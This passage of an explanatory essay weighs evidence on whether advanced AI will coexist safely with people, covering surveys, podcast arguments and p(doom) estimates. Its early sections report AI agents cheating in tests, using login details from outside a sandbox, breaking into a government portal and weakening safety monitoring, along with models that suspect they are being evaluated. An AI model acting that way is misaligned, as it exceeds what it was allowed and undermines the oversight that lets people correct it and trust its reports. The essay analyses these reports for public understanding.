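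The figures fit the hope that models behave better as they become more capable, since the first three are among the most capable available and Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation than Gemini 4 Neon. But capability can't explain why Fable 5.2 cheated five times as often as Astra, which is about equally capable, and whatever does explain it could explain the larger differences too. Even a rate of 0.8%, or one run in 125, would add up to a lot of cheating across millions of tasks, although ordinary work may give models less incentive to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do.

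Misconduct can also fall quickly from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, close to the 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the drop took about five months.

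This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can correct bad behaviour without making a model less capable. It doesn't show that the improvement came from greater intelligence, because Anthropic was trying to make its models safer as well as smarter. A developer that cared less about safety might have produced an equally capable model that behaved much worse. Mythos 5 was one of the most capable models in the world when it came out, and it still went out of bounds in more than a third of scenarios.

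Agents have misbehaved outside tests too. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its own agents, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent broke into a government data portal in Australia. In two later cases, agents weakened the company's own safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission. OpenAI said this might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

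These incidents are better evidence than a simulation would be that such behaviour happens in real work, but they don't show how often it happens, because OpenAI did not say how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. A company that looks harder for incidents, or is more willing to publish them, will also appear to have more. None of the cases shows an agent that wanted to hurt anyone. The agents seem instead to have pursued their tasks too stubbornly, as instrumental convergence would lead one to expect, though misunderstanding what an instruction allows could produce the same behaviour.

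### Models that suspect a test

A low rate of misconduct is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. Mythos 5.2 stated more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, according to the Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

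A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because of it, or it may do what it would have done anyway. Researchers could try to find out which by comparing the runs in which a model mentions a test with the runs in which it doesn't. But when a model mentions a test in 96% of runs, only about four in every hundred are left for the comparison, and those may be unusual in other ways. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

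This problem gets worse with capability, because a more intelligent model should be better at recognising an artificial situation. If results improve, models may be behaving better, recognising tests better, or both. Test recognition might explain the sharp fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, although nothing shows that it did.

War games could produce the opposite error, making a model look far less careful than it would be in a real crisis. Rivera's team told the models that their actions would have real consequences, but the nations had colours for names, such as Red and Purple. A model that recognised this as a game might launch missiles as people do in video games, because nobody gets hurt. It might also mistake a real crisis for a game, which would be a serious danger if it were advising an army.

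*AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, a 2026 position paper, argues that war games are useful for exposing an AI system's failures but cannot prove that it is safe. The same is true of tests for cheating. If a model breaks the rules in a test, the result shows that it can do so in at least some conditions. If it follows them, it may have good values, but it may also have seen no advantage in cheating or guessed that someone was watching.

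### Behaviour without overwhelming power

People can switch off, retrain or replace every system in these studies. A model that behaves well under those conditions might do so because it cares about people, because training has given it good habits, or because bad behaviour would lead to correction. These causes would lead to different behaviour if people lost the ability to correct the model. Nobody could safely test this, because the test would give a machine power that people could not take back.

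The closest substitute in this research is the dictator game, which Li and Shirado also ran. One player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who cannot refuse or retaliate. A purely selfish player would give nothing. The models' average gifts ranged from 28% of the money for DeepSeek's R1 to 50% for GPT-4o. In each of the four pairs, the model gave less when it reasoned at length, and o1 gave nothing in 16% of trials.

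Even R1 gave away a far larger share than a superintelligence would eventually have to give up to leave Earth its sunlight. But the models gave up nothing they could have used, and people have written a great deal about this game, including that an even split is fair. A model that had learned the usual answer would give the same amount whether or not it cared about the other player.

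## What experts and the public expect

No test of present models can show how a superintelligence would treat people it did not depend on, so any view on the matter has to rely on arguments. To find out where those arguments differ, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) collected those guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show about science and technology. It covered 491 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

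### Arguments from one podcast

Two language models separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and broke every argument into a conclusion and its premises. A third model compared the two versions and decided on the final one. The premises could be present facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, definitions or value judgements. The models also filled in premises that guests had left unstated, and about three-quarters of the arguments needed at least one.

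The podcast yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or does comparable permanent damage. 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different guest, and judged 82% of the 9,182 pairs inconsistent. They then identified the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two guests settled everything else. Beliefs about cause and effect accounted for 40% of these, forecasts for 26%, facts for 19% and values for 11%. Facts made up a larger share of the premises, 39%, so the two sides seem to accept most of each other's facts.

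The disagreement between Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they expect AI to develop differently. LeCun expects it to improve gradually, so that developers can add safeguards at each stage, and he expects good AI systems to stop any that go wrong. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves. He thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, and that humanity would get no second chance after a mistake on this scale.

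Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they checked them against model-written summaries, and they did not check the later steps, where the models decided what the guests disagreed about. The models also inferred about 43% of the value judgements themselves, so the low figure for values depends partly on how accurate those inferences were. Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, in which experts from both sides argued for months, also found that values were not the main source of disagreement.

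The study is a good guide to the arguments in circulation, but its counts of 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions don't measure how many experts accept them. Fridman chooses the guests, and someone with a striking opinion probably makes a better guest than a researcher who isn't sure. A guest who talks about AI for three hours can supply several conclusions, and a few guests supplied both optimistic and pessimistic ones. Guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, so a different mix of guests would have changed the balance.

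### How often intelligence is the reason for hope

Koçak and colleagues also sorted the optimists' reasoning into 38 mechanisms and counted how many chains of reasoning used each. The counts total 101. The table shows the most common mechanisms and the one closest to the claim that intelligence brings peace.

| Reason for optimism | Chains of reasoning |
|---|---|
| Nobody has a credible path to superintelligence soon | 10 |
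| The danger is people misusing AI, not AI acting on its own | 8 |
| AI did not evolve, so it lacks the drives that make people dangerous | 6 |
| Superintelligence would help humanity survive other threats | 6 |
| Other threats to humanity deserve more attention | 5 |
| A truly intelligent mind would not pursue one destructive goal | 4 |

The last of these is a version of the better-values claim. In three other chains, each with a different mechanism, greater intelligence is also a reason not to fear conflict. One guest argued that an AI clever enough to cure cancer would understand that the cure must not kill everyone. Another thought a superintelligence would be so far above us that its interests would not overlap with ours, and a third expected it to create so much wealth that nobody would need to fight over resources. Including these, the total is only 7 of the 101. Intelligence is also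 a benefit in the six chains about surviving other threats, but those chains depend on the unargued assumption that the machine would be on our side.

None of the 38 mechanisms includes the species claim. That doesn't make the claim false, but people who had hours to defend their optimism nearly always gave other reasons. Their most common reason, that superintelligence is not coming soon, doesn't address how it would behave if it did come. That reason has also become harder to defend. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that within a year the most advanced AI improved greatly at working on its own, at cyber tasks and at speeding up AI research.

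### What AI researchers say

In 2023, AI Impacts ran the best-known large survey of AI researchers. It invited about 20,000 people, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and 2,778 (about 14%) took part. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

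The mean is so much higher because some researchers gave very high answers. For example, five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would have exactly this median and mean. Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. According to the survey's summary, quoted in BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

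A low response rate matters if worried researchers are more likely to reply. On another question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The share among everyone invited would be about 5% if none of the researchers who didn't respond would have gone that high, and about 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't determine the true share from the survey alone.

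Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many of them were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics also declined, the results exaggerate how worried researchers are. AI Impacts tried to limit this problem in its 2022 survey by leaving AI risk out of the invitation and usually paying people to take part, as it explains in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*. Those steps would not have kept someone like Dietterich in the sample, because he objected after seeing the questions.

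In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that it asked about extinction or something similar in four different ways, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, so the result doesn't depend on the wording of one question. But all four questions asked people to think about disaster, which was Dietterich's complaint. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and concluded that they were not fixated on existential threats. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something already happening.

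Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone an expert on what a superintelligence would do. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the main argument for expecting a machine to resist shutdown. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about such ideas. This weakens the case for deferring to the average researcher, although people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about these ideas.

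Older surveys asked about different outcomes. Experts in one survey gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, which includes much milder outcomes than extinction (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The newest survey, which is more about policy, reportedly found that more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, November 2026). Given the stakes, a researcher could want that while putting the chance of extinction at 1%.

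None of these surveys measured how many researchers expect peaceful coexistence. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, but the remaining 95% includes futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence, so it isn't the chance of living safely with one. A future in which people live as well-kept pets might count as disempowerment in the survey, but it is coexistence in the sense used here.

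Researchers have also put the 2023 question to AI systems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers. These answers add little independent evidence, because the models were trained on text in which people discuss the same risk, and well-known people often put that risk at 10%.

### What the public expects

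Pollsters rarely ask people whether they expect to live safely alongside a superintelligence. The closest recent question is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults published on 30 September. In that survey, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% had little or no concern. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

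People can be very concerned about something they don't expect to happen, such as dying in an operation with a 2% risk of death. A YouGov survey for Yahoo News in October 2025 asked about likelihood rather than concern. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of it. Most people who had used chatbots found them helpful, so these fears do not come only from people who dislike the technology.

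Most poll respondents have no special knowledge of superintelligence, so their answers are poor evidence of how it would behave, but better evidence of how people will. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports another poll, in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. These results give some support to Jedlička's expectation that people would resist losing power to machines, although answering a poll is much easier than going on strike.

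### Estimates by individuals

Quinnipiac's poll came out three weeks after a widely reported warning from inside an AI company. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Hubinger added that the company was "trying its best".

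Others soon gave similar warnings. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board that month, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. He said most people could then die, Axios reports.

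LeCun is the best-known sceptic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as below 0.01%, at least a thousand times lower than Hubinger's. The table adds other well-known estimates from that paper and from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

| Person | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | "Doom", with no single definition |
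| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | More than 95% | "Doom", with no single definition |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | "Doom", with no single definition |

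### Why the numbers differ so much

Some of these people are answering different questions. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while the 2023 question had no deadline. A future in which people survive but never regain control would count towards some estimates but not others. Some people assume that someone builds superintelligence, while others include the chance that nobody does.

Modest disagreements about each step can lead people to very different estimates, even when they answer the same question. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence, a 50% chance that it is then dangerously misaligned and a 50% chance that people fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of disaster. Someone who puts these chances at 40%, 10% and 25% gets 1%. This fits the finding that guests on Fridman's podcast disagree mostly about forecasts and causes.

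Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered nearly the same question as the researchers in 2023, and its median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. People who fear AI are more likely to attend such an event and to make AI safety their career, so Hubinger's estimate is weak evidence of what a typical AI researcher thinks.

Incentives could bias the numbers in either direction. Some critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, but employees who own shares have a reason to play it down, because alarm makes regulation more likely. LeCun spent years at Meta, which had an interest in light regulation. Such incentives are a reason to check someone's arguments, but they don't show that the person is wrong.

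The hardest problem is that nobody can check the estimates against past cases. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many days can check whether it rained on about 70% of them. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, and if one killed everyone, nobody would be left to check the estimates. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes such numbers as gut feeling.

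Waiting to see whether humanity survives would not help much in deciding which forecasters to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 0.01%, and we think each equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, our confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to 47%, because both thought survival likely. If the first had said 95%, our confidence should fall below 5%. People can learn more by testing the beliefs behind the estimates, such as LeCun's expectation that AI will improve slowly enough for developers to add safeguards at each stage.
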